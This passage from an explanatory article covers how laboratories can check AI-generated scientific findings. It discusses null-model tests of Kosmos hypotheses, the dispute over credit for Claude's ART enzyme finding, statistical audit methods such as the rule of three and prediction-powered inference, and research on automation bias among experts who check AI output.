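Rerunning the agent's code shows only that the code produces the reported numbers. To test the conclusion, someone has to reanalyze the original data and decide for themselves how to group, filter and compare it. Ideally, they do this before reading the agent's code and before its explanation convinces them.

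The result then needs to be compared with what chance would produce. A correlation of 0.4 is no evidence that the genes in the report matter if randomly chosen genes usually give a correlation that strong. A null model makes this comparison by repeating the analysis thousands of times with random inputs.

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) used this method to test three hypotheses that Kosmos generated in radiation biology. The first was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that coordinates the response to DNA damage. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly radiation turns certain groups of genes down or up in breast cancer cells. The third was that a score based on 12 genes would predict which prostate cancers return after radiotherapy.

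| Claim | Data | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts how far genes are turned down | 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how far genes are turned up | 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
| The 12-gene score ranks patients by risk | 248 patients | 1.7% | Ambiguous |

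With only four cell lines, the p53 claim could not have met the usual 5% significance threshold. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 12, or about 8%. An expert could have seen this without running any analysis. The observed correlation was weakly negative, but "refuted" is a little too strong, because four cell lines are also too few to show that no link exists.

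The OGT result may have failed because of how the genes were grouped. Nusrat and Nusrat rebuilt the groups from the data, and their groups may differ from the ones Kosmos used. If so, the correlation depends on Kosmos's grouping, and researchers should have a reason to prefer that grouping before they build on the result.

CDO1 did much better. Its activity had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, and only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched this. That comparison is fair if Kosmos chose CDO1 for other reasons, such as what the literature suggested about it. But if Kosmos searched 10,000 genes and reported one of the strongest, a correlation of 0.70 would be unsurprising, since 39 genes in the random sample did as well. The null model must then include the search, so an expert could shuffle the response values among the 16 cell lines, rerun the whole search and record the strongest correlation,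 then repeat this a thousand times. If these searches often beat 0.70, the CDO1 result could be luck. The logs should record how Kosmos chose the gene.

The 12-gene score shows why an ordinary significance test isn't enough. A higher score went with a greater risk of recurrence, with a p-value of 0.007, which most readers would accept as strong evidence. But 37% of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. Many genes reflect how fast a tumour is growing, so almost any handful of them may predict recurrence to some extent. The score did rank patients by risk better than 98% of random scores did. Ranking is probably the fairer test, because the size of the effect depends partly on how widely a score varies between patients. Even so, the ranking was only modestly accurate, since the patient with the higher score in a pair had the earlier recurrence about 61% of the time, compared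 with 50% for guessing.

Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right. The tests also used the same datasets that Kosmos analysed, so a pattern found only in those samples would appear again. CDO1 now needs to be tested in other cell lines.

Nusrat and Nusrat recommend stating each claim so that it could be proved wrong, choosing a test that addresses it directly, building a suitable random comparison, and setting thresholds for calling the claim supported, refuted or inconclusive. The expert should fix those thresholds before seeing the result. Otherwise, the expert may be tempted to call a claim supported because the result is pleasing, or inconclusive because it is disappointing.

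### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Some claims in an announcement can hold up better than others, as a finding Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows. About 950 copies of its AI model Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. They collected more than 200,000, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Anthropic announced one of the 20, which it named ART. The system occurs in some unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of a reverse transcriptase gene beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic compared it to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, which also has a row of repeats.

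| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The enzyme gene, partner gene and repeats occur together | DNA sequences, which other scientists can examine |
| The repeats are copied into separate short RNAs during infection | Experiments by Anthropic's own scientists |
| Nobody had noticed the arrangement before | Disputed by a researcher with unpublished work |
| ART could become a gene-editing tool | None; its function is unknown |
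| Claude made the discovery autonomously | Anthropic's account and the agents' transcripts; disputed |

The laboratory work confirmed only the second claim. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues found that the repeats were highly active when the virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This suggests that the repeats have a function but doesn't show what it is. People did all the laboratory work, and all six authors work at Anthropic. Outside experts had not reviewed the paper by mid-October. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", but he was judging whether it deserves more study, not checking the result.

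The dispute over priority began with Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had been studying these systems for a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. Recul reports that he told CNN his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, but he doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" implies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had studied the enzymes for four years. Outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of evidence.

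A literature search can't settle whether Anthropic was the first to see the pattern, because it doesn't cover unpublished work. Anthropic could safely have claimed only that it had found no published description. If Mestre's account is right, Anthropic was not the first, but the pattern is more credible because someone else had also seen it.

The argument about autonomy is partly about what the word means. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous but also says that its scientists gave "high-level direction". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people chose the family of enzymes and did the experiments,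 while the agents picked out the strange-looking candidates from thousands.

Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while looking directly at the DNA sequence. An outside biologist with the full transcripts could check whether a person had pointed out the repeats first. The transcripts can't show what the model had learned in training, so they don't rule out that earlier research influenced what it noticed.

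For a laboratory deciding whether to work on ART, who deserves the credit matters much less than whether the repeats are active and what they do. The laboratory could start by repeating the infection experiment, then disable the partner gene or the repeats and see whether the virus behaves differently.

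## Auditing samples of accepted and rejected predictions

A thorough check of one report reveals little about the thousands of other predictions the same system has made. To estimate how often those are wrong, a laboratory can have experts audit a random sample. Auditing accepted predictions estimates how many are false positives. Auditing rejected predictions estimates how many valid candidates the system has wrongly rejected, and usually takes far more checks.

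### The rule of three

If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen predictions from a batch of 10,000 and all 300 are correct, the expert can report with 95% confidence that the batch's error rate is no higher than about 1%. If 1% of the batch were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct predictions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher error rate it would be smaller.

The same reasoning works for other sample sizes. If a share *p* of the batch is wrong, the chance that *n* checks find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is

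*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a random sample of n predictions contains no errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the error rate. Sixty checks without an error give a bound of about 5%, and a laboratory that wants a bound of 0.1% needs 3,000.

If the expert finds errors, the bound is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding so few. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two. With two errors in 300 checks, the estimated error rate is 0.7% and the bound is 2.1%.

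| Checks | Bound with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The size of the batch hardly affects the upper bound on the error rate unless the sample is a large part of the batch. A sample of 300 with no errors gives almost the same bound for 10,000 predictions as for 10 million. For a batch of 500, the bound would be three errors, or 0.6%.

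Requiring a sample of 300 with no errors can reject batches that are well under the 1% limit. If 0.5% of a batch is wrong, 300 checks will still find at least one error 78% of the time. To show that such a batch meets the limit, a laboratory needs a larger sample and has to tolerate a few errors. With 2,000 checks, it could allow up to 12 errors, and this batch would pass about 79% of the time.

A laboratory can choose the sample size by dividing 3 by the error rate that would change its plans. In the earlier example of tiers, 100 of the 5,000 predictions in the lowest tier, or 2%, belonged in the top tier. Dividing 3 by 0.02 gives a sample of 150, which has a 95% chance of including at least one misplaced prediction. Finding one may be enough reason to review the sorting rule.

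The formula assumes that the checks are independent, which they aren't if an expert takes 300 claims from three reports. Errors tend to cluster, as they did in the Lean projects described earlier, where all 21 unfaithful statements came from seven of the 20 papers. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes software that accounts for clustering by treating each group as one observation and working with group averages. An auditor with time to check 300 claims learns more about the system by taking one from each of 300 reports.

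An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a subgroup. Ecologists use AI to identify species in sound recordings and photographs, and *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) calls for error rates for each relevant site, season and class of animal. Estimating these separately takes many more checks. If an expert spreads 300 checks evenly over ten sites, a site with no errors in its 30 checks could still have an error rate of 10%.

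A 1% bound on the error rate in a batch of 10,000 predictions still allows 100 wrong ones, and the audit doesn't show which they are. But the bound can be used as the chance of error in the break-even rule. In the earlier example with a $50,000 loss, the $500 check broke even at a 1.25% chance of error, so the laboratory can skip the check after a clean audit of 300. If the loss is $5 million, a 1% chance of error justifies checking every prediction that someone will act on.

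### Combining expert labels with the AI's verdicts

Sometimes a laboratory wants to estimate a quantity, such as the share of images that show a certain type of cell. The AI model's own count is precise but may be biased, while experts can label only a few images. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses both. The estimate is

(average AI verdict on all items) + (average of expert label minus AI verdict on the sampled items).

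Suppose a model classifies 30% of 10,000 images as positive. Experts label a random 400, changing 7% of them from positive to negative and 3% from negative to positive. The average correction is −4 percentage points, so the estimated share of positives is 26%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the corrections vary. The corrections are −1, 0 or +1, and their variance is 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984. Dividing by the 400 labels gives 0.000246. If the 10,000 images represent a larger stream, the AI's average over them adds 0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000, or 0.000021. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of these two variances, or about 3.2 points.

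With the expert labels alone, the variance would be 0.26 × 0.74 / 400, or 0.000481, and the margin would be 4.3 points. The laboratory would need about 720 expert labels to match the combined method. The AI's verdicts help because a random sample of 400 images may include too many or too few positives, and the verdicts on all 10,000 reveal much of that imbalance.

The method remains valid when the AI is biased, as long as the experts' sample is random. Merad and colleagues tested it on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour was risky. The true share of risky conversations was about 52.5%, but an AI judge put it at 65.5%. In 1,000 simulated audits with 100 expert labels each, three versions of the combined method gave intervals that contained the true share about as often as they should. These audits were as precise as ones with 143 to 157 expert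 labels. Intervals based only on the AI judge were narrower but centred on the wrong number.

A refinement multiplies the AI's contribution by a weight, which is lower when the AI agrees less with the experts. For the images, the best weight is about 0.7. This reduces the margin to 2.9 points, so the 400 labels are worth about 890. If the AI has judged far more items than the experts have, each expert label is worth roughly

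1 / (1 − *r*²)

ordinary ones, where *r* is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the experts' labels. A correlation of 0.9 makes a label worth about five, while a correlation of 0.3 makes it worth only 1.1.

An AI checker's verdicts add little to expert labels when errors are rare. Suppose 195 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, and an AI checker flags 1,000 predictions, including 150 of the wrong ones. It catches 77% of the errors, but the correlation between its flags and the actual errors is only about 0.3 because most of the flags are false alarms. Adding its verdicts at full weight to 400 expert labels would double the margin of error compared with using the labels alone. With the best weight, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 440 expert labels alone.

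The AI's verdicts may also cost money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of items to send to the expert when the budget covers both. For the unweighted method, the best share is

√[(AI cost / expert cost) × *m* / (*v* − *m*)],

where *v* is the variance of the expert's labels and *m* is the average squared difference between the expert and the AI. For the images, *v* is 0.19 and *m* is 0.10. If an AI verdict costs 5 cents and an expert label $5, the laboratory should send about 10% of the images to experts. For the $2,500 that the original audit would cost at these prices, it could have the AI judge about 4,400 images and experts label 460 of them. The margin would fall only from 3.2 points to 3.0, so a rough split is good enough. If the AI has already judged every image, its cost no longer matters and the laboratory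 should spend the rest of the budget on labels.

When *m* is nearly as large as *v*, the AI is too inaccurate to help, and the expert should check every item. For the images, that would happen if experts reversed about 19% of the AI's verdicts instead of 10% and the true share stayed at 26%.

A laboratory with several AI checkers can also choose among them for each item. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this within one budget. The method's advantage over using a single AI model varied with the models' costs and the kinds of errors they made.

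### Checking doubtful predictions more often

The AI checker that flagged 1,000 predictions is more useful for deciding where experts should concentrate their checks. Of the flagged predictions, 15% are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the other 9,000. An expert with time for 400 checks could examine 200 flagged predictions (one in five) and 200 unflagged ones (one in 45).

On average, the expert would find 30 errors among the flagged predictions and one among the rest. Dividing 31 by 400 gives an error rate of 7.75%, about four times the true rate, because the sample contains too many flagged predictions. To correct this, each error counts for the number of predictions it represents:

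30 × 5 + 1 × 45 = 195 errors, or 1.95%.

The margin of error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 for 400 checks spread evenly. The 1.0 figure is a little too small, because finding no errors among the 200 unflagged predictions checked would lower the estimate to 150, and finding two would raise it to 240. Even with none, by the rule of three, the error rate in the unflagged group could still be as high as 1.5%, or 135 errors.

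Active inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024, extends this to samples where each item has its own chance of being checked. The estimate starts with the AI's prediction for each item. If an expert has checked the item, the method adds the difference between the expert's label and the AI's prediction, divided by the item's chance of being checked. The laboratory has to record these chances when it draws the sample. If it lets experts pick whatever looks suspicious, it can't correct the estimate afterwards.

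Having experts check an item more often when the AI is more likely to be wrong about it may not help in practice, although in theory it should. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's experiment on a post-election survey. The original sampling rule gave half the weight to the AI's uncertainty and half to a constant chance of checking each item. Using only the constant chance gave slightly narrower intervals, and on three other datasets it did about as well or better.

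An item that the AI is very confident about may have only a one in 1,000 chance of being checked. If it is checked and found to be wrong, that single error counts as 1,000 errors and can dominate the estimate. Worthless flags can also make an audit less precise. If the 1,000 flags in the example had been random, checking 200 predictions from each group would have widened the margin from 1.4 points to 1.7.

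Dividing predictions into known groups is often safer than relying on the AI's stated confidence to choose which ones to check. In Merad and colleagues' test, dividing the conversations by subject and sampling more from subjects where the AI's verdicts varied most did at least as well as using its stated confidence. A laboratory could start with a small random sample and oversample a group only if its error rate is much higher.

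Labels that experts provide to improve a model have the same problem as the uncorrected 7.75%. Active learning, a common way to train models with few labels, sends experts the items that are hardest for the model. McEwen and colleagues warn that an error rate calculated from such items is too high, and that confidence thresholds set on them won't suit ordinary data. Laboratories therefore need to reserve some of the experts' time for validation, even though this leaves less time for labeling training data.

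### Stopping an audit early

An auditor who finds five errors in the first 20 checks doesn't need to finish all 300. But the auditor can't recalculate the upper bound on the error rate after each check and stop as soon as it is low enough. Suppose a laboratory that wants to show an error rate below 1% passes a batch if the first 300 checks find no errors. Otherwise, it keeps checking and passes the batch at 475 checks with no more than one error, at 630 with two or at 776 with three. Each stopping point used alone gives a 1% bound with 95% confidence. But with all four in use, a batch with an error rate of exactly 1% has about an 11% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

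Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, compares two possible error rates, such as 1% and 3%. After each check, the auditor updates the ratio of the results' probability under a 3% error rate to their probability under a 1% rate. The ratio starts at 1. A correct prediction multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98, and a wrong one by 3. The auditor stops and concludes that the rate is 3% if the ratio reaches 19, or 1% if it falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of choosing the wrong rate near 5%, whichever of the two is true.

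If every prediction is correct, the audit ends after 145 checks. Each error adds about 54 to the number of correct predictions needed. A batch with a 1% error rate takes roughly 300 checks on average, compared with about 520 for an equally reliable audit of fixed size. The test distinguishes between two error rates but doesn't estimate the actual one, so a batch with a 2% error rate could get either verdict.

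*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this test to audits that use both AI and human checkers. Its policy, SCALE, also chooses whether to rely on an AI verdict for each item, send the item straight to an expert, or get the AI verdict first and consult an expert only if enough doubt remains. An AI verdict changes the ratio less than an expert's label does, because the AI is sometimes wrong. The laboratory chooses the pool of items in advance, and a backup test gives an answer if the pool runs out.

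In one simulated setting where the price of expert review varied, SCALE cost up to 36% less than using only experts or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The largest saving rose to 39% when the test had to be more reliable. SCALE saves little when experts are cheap, because it uses them for almost everything, or when they are very expensive, because it relies mostly on the AI.

SCALE also requires knowing how often the AI's verdicts are wrong. If this is unknown, the laboratory first has to run a pilot in which the AI and an expert judge the same items. For a single batch, the laboratory may spend more on the pilot than it saves on the audit, but if it audits similar batches every month, it can reuse the pilot's results until the AI or the material changes.

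### What a clean sample of rejects leaves open

In the earlier compound example, the model accepted 80 of the 100 actives, and the other 20 were among the 9,500 compounds it rejected. A laboratory that tested 300 randomly chosen rejects to look for missed actives would have about a 53% chance of finding none.

By the rule of three, if 300 tested rejects include no actives, up to 1% of all rejects, or about 95 compounds, could still be active. If all 95 were active, the model would have found 80 of 175 active compounds, a recall of 46%. So 300 checks, which would support a strong claim about accepted predictions, can't show that the model finds even half of the actives.

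The model rejects so many candidates that even if only a tiny share of them are active, they can outnumber the actives it found. Testing the highest-scoring rejects will probably find more of these missed actives, but it does little to lower the upper bound on how many there are. Suppose the laboratory tests 250 of the 1,000 rejects nearest the cutoff and 250 of the other 8,500. Even if none of the second 250 are active, the 8,500 could still contain about 100 actives.

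Checking the model on compounds already known to be active may be cheaper than testing compounds at random, which would take about 6,000 tests to find 60 active ones in this library. If the model accepts 60 out of 60 known actives, the rule of three puts its recall at 95% or more. But this works only if the model hasn't trained on the known actives and they are typical of the unknown ones. Known actives are often easy cases because chemists have studied similar compounds.

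Whether a laboratory should measure recall depends on what it intends to claim. Missed actives may not matter if the laboratory needs ten good starting points for a drug and already has 80. But to claim that no other compound in the library blocks the enzyme, it has to test far more of the rejected compounds.

### A stopping rule from literature screening

Systematic reviews are supposed to find all the relevant studies on a question, so they need high recall. A database search may return 10,000 abstracts, of which a few hundred are relevant. In AI-assisted screening, reviewers read some of the abstracts, and a model learns from their decisions and moves the abstracts most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The reviewers save time only if they stop before reading every abstract, but then they can't know what they have missed.

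Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) proposed a rule that tests whether recall is below a target in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. The reviewers stop following the model's ranking and read a random sample of the remaining abstracts. They then take the smallest number of missed studies that would put recall below the target, and calculate the chance of finding as few as they did in the sample if that many had been missed. If the chance is below 5%, they can stop screening.

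Let *A* be the number of relevant abstracts found before the random sample, *k* the number found in it and *T* the target recall. The smallest number of relevant abstracts that must have remained at the start of the sample for recall to be below the target is

*K* = (*A* + *k*) / *T* − *A* + 1, rounded down.

The chance of finding *k* or fewer comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite pile without putting anything back.

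Suppose reviewers have read 4,000 of the 10,000 abstracts and found 190 relevant ones. For a 95% target, *K* is 190 / 0.95 − 190 + 1, or 11. If 11 relevant abstracts were left among the remaining 6,000, a random sample of 1,430 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The reviewers can stop after about 1,430 more abstracts if none is relevant. They will have read 5,430 and saved 46% of the work. If the sample contains one relevant abstract, *K* rises to 12 and they have to extend the sample to about 2,030 abstracts.

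The rule requires a lot of checking when few studies are relevant. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections had 47 relevant abstracts among 5,999. When the reviewers had found 45 of them, 5,029 abstracts remained, and to satisfy the rule they had to exclude the possibility that three or more of those were relevant. That takes a random sample of about 3,180 with no relevant abstracts. In another collection, with 240 relevant abstracts, they had to exclude the possibility that 13 or more of the remaining 3,369 were relevant, which takes a sample of only about 690.

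The compounds are closer to the first case. With 80 actives found and a target recall of 80%, *K* is 21, so the laboratory would have to test about 1,260 rejects without finding an active. The model's actual recall is 80%, which leaves 20 actives among the rejects, so a sample that large would contain none only about 6% of the time. To show instead that recall is at least 50%, the laboratory would need to test about 350 rejects without finding an active, which would happen nearly half the time.

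### Why simpler stopping rules fail

A common alternative is to estimate the number of relevant abstracts from a small initial sample. *When to stop reviewing* (2026) gives the example of finding five relevant abstracts in a random 100 and concluding that a collection of 10,000 has about 500. The 95% range for that estimate is roughly 160 to 1,130. If the true number is 1,000, reviewers who stop at 500 miss half the relevant studies. If it is 300, they never reach 500 and read all 10,000 abstracts.

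A larger sample doesn't remove the problem. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen considered an initial sample of 1,000 abstracts drawn from a collection of 20,000, of which 500 were relevant. Reviewers who aimed for 95% recall would fall short 48% of the time, save no work 29% of the time, and both reach the target and save work only 23% of the time.

Another common rule is to stop after a set number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. In tests on 21 past reviews, stopping after 50 saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the 95% target in 39% of runs. The hypergeometric rule saved 15% and missed the target in 3.3% of runs. A version that treats the most recently ranked abstracts as a random sample saved 17% and missed the target in just under 1%. This version assumes that the model ranks relevant abstracts no worse than chance.

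In a larger test, *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 stopping methods in 223 simulated screenings based on 81 datasets. The table shows the results for four methods, with a 95% recall target for the first three.

| Method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric rule | 0% | Nearly 100% |
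| Fit a curve to the number of relevant records found so far | 23% | 84% |
| Estimate the total from the initial random sample | 51% | 89% |
| Stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row | No target | 34% |

The hypergeometric rule was the only one of the 15 methods that never stopped before reaching its recall target. A run of irrelevant records can make the simpler rules stop too early, because a model may exhaust one group of similar studies long before it finds another.

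The reliable rule often stops late. With a 95% target, reviewers who had already reached it went on to read about a third of the remaining records on average. Repke and colleagues found that accepting a lower confidence level reduced this extra reading by an average of 23% without causing any missed targets. Finn Müller-Hansen, a co-author, helped to invent the rule, but the team has published its code and simulation results. The team left out collections with fewer than 1,000 records and those where less than 1% were relevant, where the rule is likely to save the least reading.

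Callaghan and Müller-Hansen apply their rule after every abstract, which could in principle cause the same problem as repeatedly checking an error bound. They didn't formally account for this, but in their simulations the rule stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended.

### What review organisations ask for

Many published reviews don't report how the authors decided when to stop reading records. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded records without a person reading them. Of these, 57 didn't state the stopping rule, and only seven discussed the biases or limitations of excluding records this way. All the reviews in the journal *Environmental Evidence* stated the rule, but about 70% of those from Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews, did not.

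In a joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025), Cochrane and three similar organisations ask reviewers to justify any use of AI that involves judgment, show that it suits the particular review, and report the tool's version and the date of use. Reviewers who are uncertain about a tool may need to test it on part of their own material. The statement also gives an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study when one person screens abstracts alone, so a 95% recall target for AI is stricter than the standard many quick reviews set for people.

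Flemyng wrote in *Right tool, right job* in June 2026 that the field still has no agreed standard for how well an AI tool must perform. The current recommendation for all tools based on large language models is to have people verify the output or to validate the tool within the review. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from Nested Knowledge, which sells review software, quotes the same recommendations as calling stopping rules for ranked screening "largely overconfident". That description fits most of the methods Repke and colleagues tested, but not the hypergeometric rule.

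Cochrane has set provisional limits for CESAR, a study that will compare AI tools with traditional methods in about 15 review updates. The study will drop a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second test removes tools that almost certainly can't reach 95% recall, but a tool that passes may still fall short of it. A tool that finds 45 of 50 relevant studies has a measured recall of 90% and would stay, because its interval extends above 95%. One that finds 450 of 500 has the same measured recall, but the study would drop it because its interval ends below 93%. These limits make sense for choosing which tools to test further, but a team that wants to leave abstracts unread needs the lower end of the interval to be high enough.

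### When an audit expires

An audit measures a particular model's error rate on a particular kind of material, and that rate may no longer apply when either changes. Merad and colleagues say that the assumption most often broken in practice is that the labelled items resemble the rest. It usually fails because experts labelled those items earlier.

A new version of the model needs a new audit even if the developer reports that it is more accurate, since it may make different errors. If experts have already labelled 400 images, the laboratory can run the new version on them and count its mistakes against the existing labels, as long as the developer didn't train it on those images. If the system writes proofs or reports, the new version will produce different ones, so experts have to check a fresh sample.

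An audit can become useless when the candidates change, even if the model doesn't. In the compound example, precision falls from 16% to about 2% when a library has a tenth as many active compounds, so an audit of the original library would overstate the new library's hit rate about eightfold. New instruments, suppliers or types of molecule can also change the model's error rates.

An audit's error rate also stops applying when someone uses the model's own scores to select from the batch. In the earlier example, 1% of the entries in the materials database are wrong, but a third of those on the shortlist of exceptional materials are. An accurate audit of the whole database could therefore badly mislead a researcher who used only the shortlist. The shortlist needs its own audit, and with 150 entries it may be practical to check them all. Similarly, if a laboratory tries 20 confidence cutoffs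 on its audited sample and keeps the one with the fewest errors, the low error rate is partly luck, so the laboratory should measure it again on a new sample.

An audit record should state the model version, the dates, where the items came from and how the laboratory selected them, so that anyone who wants to rely on the result later can see whether it still applies.

Gradual changes are harder to notice, so a model in regular use needs continuing audits. Testing each weekly batch separately at the usual 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 weeks, even if nothing has changed. Merad and colleagues' software uses confidence sequences, which are bounds wide enough to hold across all the audits at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays near the chosen limit. Each batch needs at least about 50 expert labels for this to work well.

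Their monitor tracks the average error rate since the audits began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent problem. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate for 50 weeks and then jumps to 5%. The overall average doesn't pass 2% for another 17 weeks. Averaging only the most recent weeks would show the jump sooner, but it leaves fewer labels in each estimate.

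## Keeping expert checks attentive and independent

The audits in the previous section treated the expert's verdict as correct. If experts miss errors, an audit makes the AI system look more reliable than it is. When an expert checks 300 predictions and finds no errors, the upper bound on the batch's error rate is 1% only if the expert would have caught every error. The same result gives an upper bound of 1.4% if the expert detects 70% of errors, and 3.3% if the expert detects 30%.

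### Automation bias

Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) gives an example from a team of oncologists and data scientists that builds prediction tools for cancer care. In 2025 the team noticed clinicians unconditionally trusting a tool's predictions in cases where the team knew some were wrong.

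In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly taken from it, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors.

The researchers varied three things. Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions affected later answers. Half of the workers could also win £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured how well everyone did on the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

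Workers who had to enter the correct figure missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That result would still be worse for a laboratory where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's answers and another correct them.

First impressions and the bonus made no meaningful difference, but workers who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures.

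Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31%. They spent about as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right, so a laboratory can't rely on time logs to tell which checks worked.

Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors people would have made without one. The 31% may reflect missing knowledge more than trust in AI.

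### Clinicians and scientists

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts as well as online workers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since no patient's care depended on the answers. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, far more than in a real system.

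Experts can also overlook something because the AI didn't flag it. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A mathematician checking a proof in which an AI system has marked the doubtful steps could likewise miss an error in an unmarked step.

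Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

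Experts may still make more correct decisions overall with AI, even if it makes its own mistakes harder for them to notice. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

Automation bias also seems to be weaker in people's real jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. The evidence was much weaker or absent where specialists did tasks from their own work. In a real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians' notes showed no sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. This doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

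There is less evidence about scientists. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts by researchers who had used AI to help write code. More than half said they had run the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Their confidence in their checking was unrelated to which checks they reported. Some probably did more than they reported, but an expert's stated confidence is poor evidence of a thorough check.

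Scientists miss many errors even when no AI is involved. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. More than 400 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found roughly 30% of the errors. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper, so the study doesn't show that they would have accepted the papers. But a laboratory that assumes its experts catch 80% of errors should have measurements to support that.

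Together, these studies make it likely that wrong AI output misleads scientists too, but a laboratory can't use any of them to estimate by how much.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

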